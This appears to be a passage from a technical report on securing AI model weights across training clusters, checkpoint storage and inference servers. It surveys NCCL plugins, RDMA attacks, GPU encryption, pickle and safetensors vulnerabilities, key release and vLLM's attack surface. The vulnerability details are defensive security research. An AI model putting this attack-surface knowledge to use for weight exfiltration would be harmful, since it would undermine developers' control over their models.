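| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "expert" sub-networks | Activations, sent to the experts chosen for each token | No |
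| Context parallelism | Part of a long text | Intermediate results of the attention calculation | No |

Gradients can also expose the weights. Someone with the starting weights, the optimizer's settings and every later gradient could in principle recompute the finished model. This would require recording a whole training run, so copying the weights directly is far easier.

Inference uses the same methods, but it has no gradients and usually no reason to gather weights. When Meta served Llama 3 405B from two servers, it split the model by layers, so only activations passed between the servers.

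*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes a mixed scheme that Meta developed for larger clusters. The GPUs form groups, each with a full copy of the model. Weights move only within a group, and the groups exchange gradients. Meta chose this scheme so that training could continue when one group failed, but the scheme also keeps weights off the connections between groups, which can run between data center buildings.

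### The weights that each Llama 3 GPU gathers

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, using 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way sharded data parallelism. Tensor and pipeline parallelism split the model into 128 parts, so each GPU worked on about 6.3 GB of weights at 2 bytes per parameter. Sharded data parallelism split each part across 128 GPUs, so a GPU needed to store only about 49 MB of weights between steps. At the start of a step, it gathered the rest of its part from 127 GPUs in other servers.

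Meta's description of the run supports this scheme, with two refinements. First, Meta kept the gathered weights after the forward pass to avoid a second all-gather, whereas many sharded systems discard them and gather them again for the backward pass. The full 6.3 GB therefore stayed in each GPU's memory for most of the step. Second, the shares differed slightly because Meta gave the first and last pipeline stages one layer fewer than the others. The model's published dimensions imply about 6.1 GB per GPU in those two stages and 6.4 GB in the rest.

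Across the cluster, one such all-gather delivered about 103 TB of weights, equal to 127 copies of the model. Each GPU had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, which could deliver 6.3 GB in about an eighth of a second. Gradients used more bandwidth than weights because Meta summed them at 4 bytes per parameter.

Because tensor parallelism stayed inside each server, NVLink carried mostly activations. Weights moved between GPUs in different servers, over the Ethernet network. In a layout like this, encrypting only NVLink would leave the weight traffic exposed.

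### Why NCCL can read weights it doesn't carry

A job that uses only tensor and pipeline parallelism sends no weights through NCCL, but NCCL still runs in the process that holds them, and its GPU programs share an address space with the model's. NCCL is therefore a privileged component even in these jobs, and it is a direct handler in jobs where it gathers weights.

NCCL can also load four kinds of plugins. *Network* plugins move the data, *tuners* choose the algorithm, *profilers* record timings, and *environment* plugins change settings. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) points out that they all run as native code with the full rights of the process. A tuner needs little more than the type of operation, the amount of data and the number of GPUs, but it could read any weights in the process. Major cloud providers supply their own tuners, so users have more companies to trust. NCCL's own inspector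 plugin has crashed production training jobs through deadlocks and use-after-free bugs.

Zheng addresses this by writing the tuning and profiling rules in a restricted form that a verifier checks before they run, so the rules can read only the inputs meant for them. In a test with 14 programs, the verifier accepted the seven safe ones and rejected the seven unsafe ones, each with a different kind of bug. Running the rules this way added 80 to 130 nanoseconds per decision, which is negligible for large transfers.

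This could remove the individual rules from the trusted computing base (TCB), but it adds the verifier, a compiler and about 2,500 lines of plugin code. The design guards against operators' mistakes, not hostile users, and the native code that transfers the data stays in place.

Meta's version of the library, NCCLX, keeps track of even more memory. Si and colleagues found NCCL's intermediate copies too slow for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. NCCLX instead lets the network card read a tensor where it is and write it straight to its destination. Software must first register that memory with the card, and Meta built two ways to do this:

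- In *auto-registration* mode, NCCLX tracks every GPU memory segment that PyTorch's allocator creates. It registers a segment when a collective operation first uses it. If PyTorch has put weights and activations in the same segment, sending the activations could make the weights accessible to the card as well.
- In *memory-pool* mode, developers label the tensors to be sent, and PyTorch places them in a separate area that is registered in advance.

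Meta introduced the pool for speed, but it should also expose less memory. PyTorch can still put other tensors in the pool when memory runs short, so the separation isn't strict.

NCCLX passes each request either to the original NCCL code or to Meta's own transport code, so a developer who adopts it has to trust both.

### Components and suppliers below NCCL

NCCL includes its own code for RDMA and for ordinary network connections, so some of the layers below are optional.

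| Component | Main suppliers | Role | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network plugin | NVIDIA, AWS, other cloud and network companies | Connects NCCL to a particular network | Direct handler if it copies the data, otherwise privileged |
| UCX or libfabric | Open-source projects with industry backing | Offers one interface to several kinds of network | Same as the plugin |
| rdma-core | Linux RDMA developers and card makers | Lets programs use RDMA cards | Privileged |
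| Kernel RDMA code | Linux developers and card makers | Registers memory and sets up connections | Privileged |
| Network-card firmware | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD, AWS | Helps the card read, send and write data | Direct handler |
| Switches | NVIDIA, Arista and others | Forward the data | Direct handlers if the traffic is unencrypted |

AMD's equivalent of NCCL is RCCL, which *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) describes as an extension of NCCL's design to AMD GPUs. AWS customers with NVIDIA GPUs usually keep NCCL and add AWS's plugin, which uses libfabric to reach AWS's own network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter. Moving to AMD or AWS therefore changes suppliers but leaves the number of layers roughly the same.

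Few published sources give the size of this software. *Challenges of the RDMA Subsystem*, a 2019 presentation by Mellanox, the network-card maker that NVIDIA later bought, gives about 400,000 lines in 540 files for the RDMA code in the Linux kernel. That count is seven years old and includes drivers for many cards that a given server lacks. Ordinary programs could make more than 150 different calls to the code. In 2016, developers found that the original way of submitting those calls was a serious security hole, and they later built a replacement.

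Hu and colleagues give no line count for NCCL. NCCL, UCX, libfabric and rdma-core are all open source, so an auditor can count the lines of code in the installed versions. Network-card firmware is normally closed source.

An operating system can't fully compensate for flaws in that firmware. RDMA lets a program start a transfer without a system call, so the kernel has to rely on the card to isolate programs from each other. Mellanox acknowledged that reviewing a driver is hard because "lots of important information is secret", and asked who would do the reviewing even if that information were public.

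Network switches with NVIDIA's SHARP technology can add up gradients themselves, which reduces traffic. A switch has to read the gradients to add them, so end-to-end encryption that hides them from the switch would prevent this.

### Memory keys and RDMA attacks

When a program registers memory, the card creates a local key and a remote key for that region. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) explains that a program on another server must supply the remote key and a memory address to access it. The card checks the request and carries it out. An attacker who guesses both values can read or overwrite the region.

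Remote keys control access but don't encrypt the data. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) shows that an RDMA packet can carry the address and remote key in its header, next to the data. On Ethernet, both the header and the data are unencrypted by default. Common encryption methods in the operating system, such as TLS and IPsec, don't protect RDMA traffic because it bypasses the kernel.

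Developers may leave a lot of memory registered because registering it is slow. Si and colleagues found that registering a medium-sized buffer usually takes from hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds, but can take up to 100 milliseconds. Registering only what each transfer needs and then revoking access would be safer but could slow training considerably.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested these protections against attackers in the network and on the connected servers. The researchers could impersonate a legitimate sender and inject packets, access memory without permission, and block service. In a talk on the work, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations.

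Later and related work widened the problem:

- *NeVerMore* (2022) extended packet injection from RDMA over Ethernet to InfiniBand, a type of network designed for RDMA. It used the attacks to compromise a protocol for remote storage.
- *Pythia* describes a side channel in a Mellanox card, the ConnectX-4. By timing its own requests, an attacker could infer whether another user had accessed particular data. This reveals patterns of use, not the data itself.
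- Xing and Hsu note that RDMA systems can't produce audit trails for forensics. A theft by RDMA might therefore leave no record on the server that held the weights.

Most of this research concerns networks that several users share. A developer who trains on a dedicated cluster doesn't share the network with outsiders, so an attacker would first have to take over a server, network card or switch. Newer cards may also lack some of the flaws.

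On a cluster like Meta's, malware in the training process on one server could get 1/16 of the model's weights, or about 51 GB, without an RDMA flaw, because the server's eight GPUs together hold one of the 16 pipeline stages. The attacker would need access to a server from every stage to get the whole model. An RDMA flaw could make that easier by letting one infected server read registered memory on the others.

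### Encryption between GPUs in a server

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has a confidential mode for servers with eight GPUs. This mode puts the GPUs and the four NVLink switches between them in one confidential virtual machine (CVM), and attestation covers the switches as well. But it does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so the switches stay in the TCB, and anyone who can tap the connections inside the server must also be trusted.

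Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, and NVIDIA supports this for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 boards. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the GPUs have hardware that encrypts at close to the link's full speed.

Asad and Grunseid report that encryption reduced NCCL bandwidth by 10% on four B200s, but their all-reduce figures fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a 16% loss. The delay for a small write between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, which particularly affects expert parallelism.

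If only the GPUs hold the keys, NVLink encryption should remove the switches between them from the TCB. But in confidential mode, NVLink switches can't *multicast*, or send one GPU's data to several others at once, and some of NCCL's faster algorithms depend on this. The loss may be modest, since Zheng found that on eight B300s without confidential mode, an ordinary ring beat NCCL's default multicast algorithm by 5–27% for transfers of 4 to 128 MiB. The multicast algorithm was better for larger transfers, by about 20% at 8 GiB.

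### Encryption between servers

NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in confidential mode, so a network card can't read the GPU's protected memory. Data for another server would have to pass through the CVM, which would encrypt it before handing it to the card. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copies from the GPU to the CVM at 10 GB per second, which would use only a fifth of a 400-gigabit connection.

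A newer standard, TDISP, may avoid this by letting a CVM admit a PCIe device to its trusted environment and exchange encrypted data with it directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes TDISP as a way to connect GPUs without staging buffers. Both the CPU and the GPU must support it, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. A network card admitted in the same way could exchange data with the GPU faster, but its firmware would become part of the TCB.

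The network can also encrypt traffic. The access tokens in InfiniBand and similar networks protect only weakly against eavesdroppers, so Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, a protocol in which the network cards encrypt and authenticate each message. For Ethernet, Inavolu and Hasan use MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic on a network link. They run it on a *data processing unit* (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system.

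In this design, the server copies outgoing data to a buffer on the DPU, where software builds the RDMA packets and hardware encrypts them. This protects against someone tapping the cable, but the DPU's software handles the plaintext. MACsec normally works from one device to the next, so a switch along the path would also decrypt the data.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing from a server to a rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network that joins them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes its speed as near-native. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software encrypts traffic between systems end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second.

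| Protection | Can leave the TCB | Stays in the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink encryption on Blackwell or Rubin | NVLink switches and cables | GPU firmware, driver, NCCL and its plugins |
| MACsec on each network link | Network cables | Switches, cards or DPUs, and the software above them |
| End-to-end encryption on the card or DPU | Network cables and switches | Firmware and software on the card or DPU, and the software above it |
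| Encryption inside the CVM | Network cards, their firmware and switches | Guest operating system, NCCL and its plugins |

NCCL still handles plaintext weights under all of these methods, because it works on the data before encryption and after decryption. Rack-scale encryption helps inference more than training. The 16 GPUs that Meta used to serve Llama 3 405B would fit in one Rubin rack, but each copy of the model took 128 GPUs during training. Gathering weights from the 127 other copies would still move them between racks.

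A single server that holds the whole 8-bit version of the model needs NVLink but no RDMA between GPUs, unless the operator uses RDMA for other work, such as sending attention caches to another server. Without RDMA, the operator can leave out the network plugins, UCX, rdma-core and the kernel's RDMA drivers. NCCL may also be used less, since the serving software that Asad and Grunseid tested used its own all-reduce. A training cluster with sharded data parallelism needs all these layers because its weights cross the network throughout the run.

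## Checkpoint storage and the delivery of weights to inference servers

A training cluster sends weights between GPUs and also to storage, where the copies last far longer. Inference servers eventually get their weights from these stored copies, so training clusters and inference servers both depend on the software that writes, keeps and delivers them.

### What a checkpoint contains

Training with Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps 14 bytes of data for each parameter. The GPUs compute with a 2-byte copy of the weights. Many updates are too small to register at that precision, so the optimizer applies them to a separate 4-byte copy. Adam also keeps two 4-byte running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a checkpoint size of 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model,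 which is also 14 bytes per parameter.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Optimizer's running averages | 8 | 3.24 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

A checkpoint like this contains two copies of the model, either of which is enough for a thief. An inference server needs only the 810 GB working copy, about a seventh of the checkpoint's total size.

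A 5.67 TB checkpoint spread over Meta's 16,384 GPUs is about 346 MB per GPU, well within the range Meta reported. Tectonic could write it in about 2.8 seconds at its sustained speed, or 0.8 seconds at its peak of 7 TB per second. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, these writes came in bursts that briefly saturated the storage network. Tectonic's 240 PB would hold about 42,000 such checkpoints if Meta stored nothing else there, so Meta would rarely have to delete old ones for lack of space.

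### From GPU memory to storage and back

Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the checkpointing system of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It saves a checkpoint as follows:

1. The training processes agree on who saves what. Many groups of GPUs hold the same weights, so a coordinator divides the work and each piece is written only once.
2. Each process copies its pieces from the GPU to a reserved area of CPU memory. Training continues while the later steps run in the background.
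3. Other processes on the same server *serialize* the pieces, which means turning them into a sequence of bytes, and write them to files in shared memory.
4. Upload threads send the files to storage.

A single metadata file records which tensor each piece belongs to, its position within that tensor and its location in the stored files. To load a checkpoint, each process looks up the pieces it needs, reads them into CPU memory and copies them to its GPU. GPUs that need the same piece pass it to one another. The job that loads the checkpoint can use a different number of GPUs from the job that saved it, or divide the model differently, which engineers call *resharding*.

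On a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 8,960 GPUs, saving paused training for 0.59 seconds and took 51 seconds in all. Loading took 129 seconds.

ByteCheckpoint has about 20,000 lines of Python and builds on PyTorch's own checkpointing code. It stores checkpoints in HDFS, an open-source distributed file system that ByteDance rewrote in C++, including the client and the storage servers. The new version holds hundreds of petabytes and can read or write 10 TB per second. Wan and colleagues give no line count for this version. ByteDance keeps every checkpoint so that it can trace problems later, so another program moves older ones from solid-state drives to hard disks.

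Many jobs besides the original training run read checkpoint files. Over six months, ByteDance counted 1,870 cases of resharding to resume pre-training, 13,080 to move a model to another stage of training and 19,844 to evaluate one, or about 190 a day in total. Evaluation runs on separate machines, which also need access to the weights.

Before ByteCheckpoint, engineers resharded with separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, converted it and uploaded the result. When training had to resume, this took 31 minutes on average and left another copy in storage. ByteCheckpoint reshards during loading instead. ByteDance made this change for speed, but it also means there is no conversion job or extra copy to protect.

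### Where to encrypt a checkpoint

The point at which encryption happens determines how much of this storage software a developer has to trust.

| Where encryption happens | Can leave the TCB | Stays in the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| Training process, before writing | Storage client, storage servers, drives, backup and migration tools | Training process, encryption library, key service |
| Storage client | Storage servers, drives, backup and migration tools | The above, plus the client |
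| Storage servers | Drives | The above, plus the servers, their administrators and any backup tool that reads through them |
| Drives | Nothing while the system is running | All of the storage software |

Encryption in the drives protects data from someone who steals a drive, but not from an attacker who requests a file from the storage service.

ByteCheckpoint's saving pipeline copies, serializes and uploads data, but doesn't encrypt it. A developer could add an encryption stage before the upload, but it would have to encrypt the data in small pieces. A process that reshards a checkpoint reads only parts of each file, and would otherwise have to decrypt the whole file to read them.

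Two published designs encrypt model files in pieces. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each tensor its own random key and encrypts all these keys under a master key. A signed header lists the conditions for access, and a key service checks them before releasing the master key. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts the weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB. According to its documentation, *Tensor Encryption*, the scheme doesn't detect reordered or missing chunks.

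Both designs leave tensor names and shapes readable, which reveals much of the model's architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the architecture kept secret along with the weights, so a developer who follows their advice would have to encrypt the names and shapes too.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the sensitive tensors to save time. That may suit a company that has fine-tuned part of a public model, but it makes little sense if all of a model's weights are secret, because a thief could read most of them without decrypting anything.

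Keys are harder to handle in training than in inference, because an inference node only has to decrypt, while a training job encrypts every checkpoint and has to read one back after a crash. If the job uses the same key throughout, malware in the training process can decrypt every earlier checkpoint it can reach. A separate key for each checkpoint, which the key service releases only for a restart, would limit how many checkpoints the malware could decrypt.

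### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested a proof of concept on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Encryption made saving about 60% slower on average, but most of the delay came from copying data. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took an extra 0.21 seconds, with 0.17 seconds spent making a second copy in memory and 0.05 seconds on encryption.

Encryption slowed loading much more. The largest model took 95 seconds to load through PyTorch, compared with 1.6 seconds without encryption, and peak memory use tripled. Decryption was again a small part of the loading time, at 14% for the same tensor. Almost all the rest was copying, including the transfer of the data to Python.

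Tensorizer avoids the extra copies by encrypting data in place and reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. At that speed, one server could decrypt the 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B in about 12 seconds. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* shows that vLLM can load encrypted Tensorizer files.

A rough calculation suggests that encryption would hardly slow a large training run, so speed is a poor reason to leave it to the storage service. If ByteDance's 405-billion-parameter model also needed 14 bytes per parameter, each of its 8,960 GPUs had about 633 MB to save. Encrypting that much data takes about a tenth of a second at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, while the whole save takes 51 seconds and mostly runs in the background.

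### File formats and code execution

If checkpoints are saved with *pickle*, anyone who can write to checkpoint storage can run code in the next training job that reads from it, unless the job verifies the file first. Pickle is Python's general format for storing objects, and PyTorch has traditionally used it to save models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* warns that a malicious file posing as a model can give an attacker full control of the computer that loads it.

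PyTorch has a safer mode, *weights_only*, that is supposed to accept only the kinds of object a model needs. It has had at least two serious flaws:

- CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code in spite of the restriction. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.
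- CVE-2026-24747 let a malicious file corrupt memory, which could also lead to code execution. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

Hugging Face designed the *safetensors* format to replace pickle, and its files contain no instructions to execute. A file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. The header, written in JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw data. Hugging Face's documentation, *safetensors*, puts the library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that TensorFlow used. The 400-line figure dates from around 2023 and excludes the library that parses the header.

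The security firm Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks reviewing the safetensors library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. None let a safetensors file run code. The most notable was that the library accepted extra data at the end of a file. The reviewers used this to build files that were valid in two formats at once, so one program could load a harmless model and another could load a backdoored one from the same file. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files.

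Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, by the reviewers' count. One of the nine was that a tool for converting old PyTorch files could run malicious code from them. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, so the tool can still run that code if the user agrees. The reviewers also recommended replacing JSON because different parsers can interpret the same header differently, but the format still uses it.

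The audit is good evidence for the 2023 version of safetensors, but it doesn't cover later changes. The supplier has also changed, because safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

An inference node can easily reject every format except safetensors, because it needs little more than tensors. A training job also has to save its position in the training data, the state of its random number generator, and other such information. ByteCheckpoint packs some of this extra state into a separate serialized object. A cluster that stores its weights in safetensors may therefore still need a second, more flexible format.

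### Releasing the key to an inference node

When a model is finished, the developer can encrypt the inference copy and send it through untrusted storage and networks. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, only a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that has passed attestation receives the decryption key, so the host's disks and storage software handle only ciphertext.

NVIDIA divides responsibility among several parties. Three of them could expose the weights through a mistake or an attack:

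- The model provider supplies the serving code and decides which software may receive the key.
- The confidential-computing software provider supplies the guest image and the attestation programs.
- The key-release authority keeps the list of approved values and enforces the policy.

The server operator runs Kubernetes, storage and firmware updates, but is trusted only to keep the service available. This is the design's main attraction for a developer who wants to run a model in a customer's building.

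Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. If the service runs inside the enclave, the key never leaves, but this is hard to build because some enclaves have nowhere to store a key permanently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this third option. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a node has to load weights.

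None of this protects the copies left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready or training inside an enclave from the start. Destroying them conflicts with ByteDance's practice of keeping every checkpoint, unless those checkpoints are encrypted too.

The loader that reads the weight files and copies them into GPU memory is a direct handler on every node, and developers can choose among several. NVIDIA found that its Run:ai Model Streamer, which also reads safetensors files, loaded models faster than the loaders from Hugging Face and CoreWeave. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes how the inference server SGLang can skip most of this work after a restart. A separate program keeps the weights in GPU memory and shares them with the server. For a model with about a trillion parameters, this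 reduced the time to load weights from 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. The weights therefore stay in GPU memory when the server crashes, and one more program can read them.

### Fresh weights during reinforcement learning

A *sealed* inference node would load approved weights once and have no software for replacing or exporting them. That works for a finished model, but not for one still being trained with *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, inference servers run the model to produce many answers, and another program scores them. The training GPUs then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The inference servers therefore need new weights for each new round of training.

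Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published the software it uses for these updates. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The program copies weights from CPU memory to GPU memory. They may have come from disk or directly from the training program.
2. It broadcasts them, a batch at a time, to a buffer on every GPU.
3. The inference server on each GPU copies the parts it needs from the buffer.

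Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, or about 1 TB at 8 bits each. Updating one copy on 16 GPUs took 14.4 seconds, and updating 16 copies on 256 GPUs took 16.0 seconds. The larger test therefore delivered around 16 TB of plaintext weights in 16 seconds. An earlier release took 21.5 seconds for the same update, according to its package page, *Checkpoint Engine*. Moonshot reports that an update across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds.

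The broadcast is efficient, but it exposes more of the model on each machine. Each GPU in this test holds a sixteenth of the weights during normal inference, but all the weights pass through its buffer during an update. Malware on a single inference server could therefore record the whole model in one update, whereas in Meta's training layout one server held only a sixteenth of it.

The installation file for version 0.1.2 of the package is only 20 KB, but version 0.4.0 has nine dependencies, including PyTorch and two packages for running a web service. Users following the instructions start vLLM in development mode so that the update program can control it. In the version for SGLang, new weights arrive through an administrative interface, and the server and the update script must share an administrator key.

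In an optional mode, existing inference servers send weights from their CPU memory over RDMA to a new server when it joins. This departs further from the idea of a sealed node, because an inference server then needs software for exporting weights, which RAND's proposed device must not have.

The simplest approach is to treat inference servers used in reinforcement learning as part of the training cluster and seal only the nodes that serve finished models. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would then run much of its inference on unsealed machines.

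Alternatively, the nodes could accept new weights but never send any out. The training program would encrypt and sign each update, and a small receiver on the node would check it, decrypt it and load it. Attestation normally covers the node's software and not the weights, so the key service wouldn't need to approve the node again for every update. Each of the two servers that together hold a copy of Kimi K2 would have to decrypt about 500 GB. At Tensorizer's speed this would take 15 seconds, about as long as the whole update now takes, although some of it could overlap with the transfer. The broadcast would also have to change, because no server should have access to the whole model and because NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't let network cards write directly to protected GPU memory.

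## The vLLM inference server on one machine and on many

A node needs a serving program to answer requests with its model weights. vLLM is the most widely used open-source one, according to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026). It handles input from strangers on the same machine as the weights, although many of its parts never use the weights.

### One request through vLLM

Suppose an operator serves the 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B on one server with eight H100s. By the formula in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, this takes ten processes: an API server, an engine core and one worker for each GPU. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through the code as it stood in August 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

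1. The API server receives the request over the web. It splits the prompt into tokens, decodes any images or audio, and passes the result to the engine core.
2. The engine core's *scheduler* chooses which requests to run in the next step. It also reserves space for them in the *KV cache*, which keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.
3. The GPU workers, which loaded the weights at startup, run the model on all the chosen requests together.
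4. The *sampler* picks each request's next token from the probabilities that the model computed.
5. The engine core checks whether the answer is complete. If it isn't, the request goes back to the scheduler.
6. The API server turns the tokens into text and sends it to the user. If the model has asked to use a tool, such as a search engine, a *tool-call parser* extracts the tool's name and arguments from the text.

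Only the third step uses the weights.

| Part | Process | Outside software it uses | Relation to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface | API server | FastAPI, Uvicorn | Same machine |
| Tokenizer and media decoders | API server | transformers, media libraries | Same machine |
| Scheduler and cache manager | Engine core | ZeroMQ, for messages | Same machine |
| Compiler for output grammars | Engine core | xgrammar and others | Same machine |
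| Weight loader and model layers | GPU worker | PyTorch, cuBLASLt | Needs them |
| Attention programs | GPU worker | FlashAttention, FlashInfer | Same process |
| Sampler | GPU worker | PyTorch | Same process |
| Tool-call parser | API server | Mostly vLLM's own code | Same machine |

vLLM's developers split the program into processes for speed and tidiness, not for security. The processes normally run in one container under one user account, so an attacker who takes over the API server can often open the weight files or read a worker's memory. The API server can also send the engine control commands. On an ordinary installation, all the parts in the table are therefore in the trusted computing base (TCB).

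Gordic describes a "headless" mode in which a server runs only the engine core and the workers, and takes requests from an API server on another machine. An operator could use this mode to keep the web interface, media decoders and tool-call parser off every machine that holds weights. The engine would still have to treat messages from the API server as potentially hostile.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases decryption keys to an attested application inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) instead of to the whole guest, so an administrator who opens a shell in the guest can't get them. This doesn't protect the weights from a flaw in the serving program's web interface, because the interface is part of the application that receives the keys.

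### The size of vLLM and its competitors

More than 2,000 people have contributed to vLLM, according to Factory's *vLLM*, a machine-generated guide to the source code. The release notes for *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, count 594 commits (sets of changes) by 277 contributors, 91 of them new to the project. Luu thanks people at about a dozen companies for help with testing, including AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

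vLLM's developers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, and they aim to release a new version every two weeks. A reviewer approving every release would have to read hundreds of changes each time. Operators of an inference node can skip releases, but they then miss the security fixes in them.

File sizes give only a rough idea of vLLM's growth. The compressed source archive grew from 8.9 MB for version 0.9.2 in July 2025 (SourceForge, 2025) to 36.1 MB for version 0.22.0 in May 2026 (SourceForge, 2026). The archive includes tests and documentation, so the code itself may not have quadrupled. Over the same period, the default package for x86 servers shrank from 383 MB to 261 MB. That package contains compiled GPU programs but not PyTorch or NVIDIA's math libraries, and its size depends heavily on which chips the programs support.

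The number of direct dependencies varies with the hardware, because vLLM's developers keep a separate list for each platform. An operator can read the exact number from the installed package. Some dependencies are hard to remove. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) points out that many of vLLM's attention programs are wrappers around outside libraries and can't run without them. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) gives the licences of the main software that vLLM 0.19.0 depends on. PyTorch and FlashAttention are open source, while CUDA and cuBLASLt, which multiplies matrices on NVIDIA GPUs, are proprietary.

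Luu says these dependencies used to change without warning. Tests would pass one day and fail two days later because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer. The team now pins the version of every package in its tests, including indirect dependencies. It also keeps compiled code in a shared cache to avoid recompiling it. Only the machines that build the main branch can write to this cache, so anyone who uses the resulting packages depends on those machines.

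SGLang, vLLM's closest open-source competitor, had nearly 300,000 lines of Python in December 2025, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025). This figure excludes SGLang's code in other languages. Debian counts about five times as much Python in PyTorch, which SGLang also needs.

NVIDIA divides the work differently, between two programs. TensorRT-LLM runs language models on NVIDIA GPUs, using GPU programs tuned for each hardware generation. Triton Inference Server accepts requests for many kinds of model and passes them to *backends*, one of which is TensorRT-LLM. (The server is unrelated to the Triton programming language, which vLLM uses for some GPU programs.) An operator can leave out the backends for other frameworks, but the Python backend is harder to drop because NVIDIA's usual setup for TensorRT-LLM relies on it to convert between text and tokens.

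Schambach and colleagues ran Triton and TensorRT-LLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a confidential virtual machine with one H200. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 35% to 74%, and the increase was smallest for large batches. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of less than 1% on one newer GPU with tuned software, so changing the serving program's settings may matter more than switching to a different program.

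### What inference drops and adds

An inference server does less with the weights than a training program, but it does much more with outside input.

| Training only | Mainly or only inference |
|---|---|
| Gradients and the software that combines them | Requests from strangers over the web |
| The optimizer and its running averages | Decoders for images, audio and video that users send |
| Loading and shuffling of training data | Tool-call parsers and grammar compilers |
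| Frequent checkpoints | Loaders for many model and number formats |
| Recovery of one job across thousands of GPUs | KV caches, and software to store and share them |

Training on images also needs media decoders, but the developer chooses the files and can decode them in advance. An inference server has to decode whatever a user sends.

Software that doesn't perform a task may still contain the code for it. vLLM switches PyTorch to inference mode, which stops the autograd engine from recording operations, but the engine remains in the library. Similarly, Zhang and Ali-Eldin's inference jobs loaded about as many shared libraries as their training jobs.

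Much of the software that inference adds is there to serve vLLM's wide range of users. Factory counts about 290 model implementations in the repository. Luu says vLLM supports over 1,000 architectures, presumably including many that it runs through the transformers library. vLLM also supports more than ten schemes for storing weights at lower precision and at least four libraries that force output to follow a grammar. A developer who serves one private model needs only one implementation, one number format and perhaps one grammar library, and could remove the rest without any loss to users.

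The remaining additions are the ones that strangers can reach. A private chat service can do without 289 model implementations, but it needs a tokenizer, and most commercial services also offer tool calls and image input.

### Flaws in the web interface and parsers

vLLM's web interface can check the server's own API keys. CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access* describes a flaw that let attackers skip this check in versions 0.3.0 to 0.21.x. The security firm X41 found it during an audit, and version 0.22.0 fixed it. Attackers could use the model and reach the code behind the check without an account, though the flaw didn't give them access to the weights. A gateway on another machine could check the keys instead, since this doesn't require the weights.

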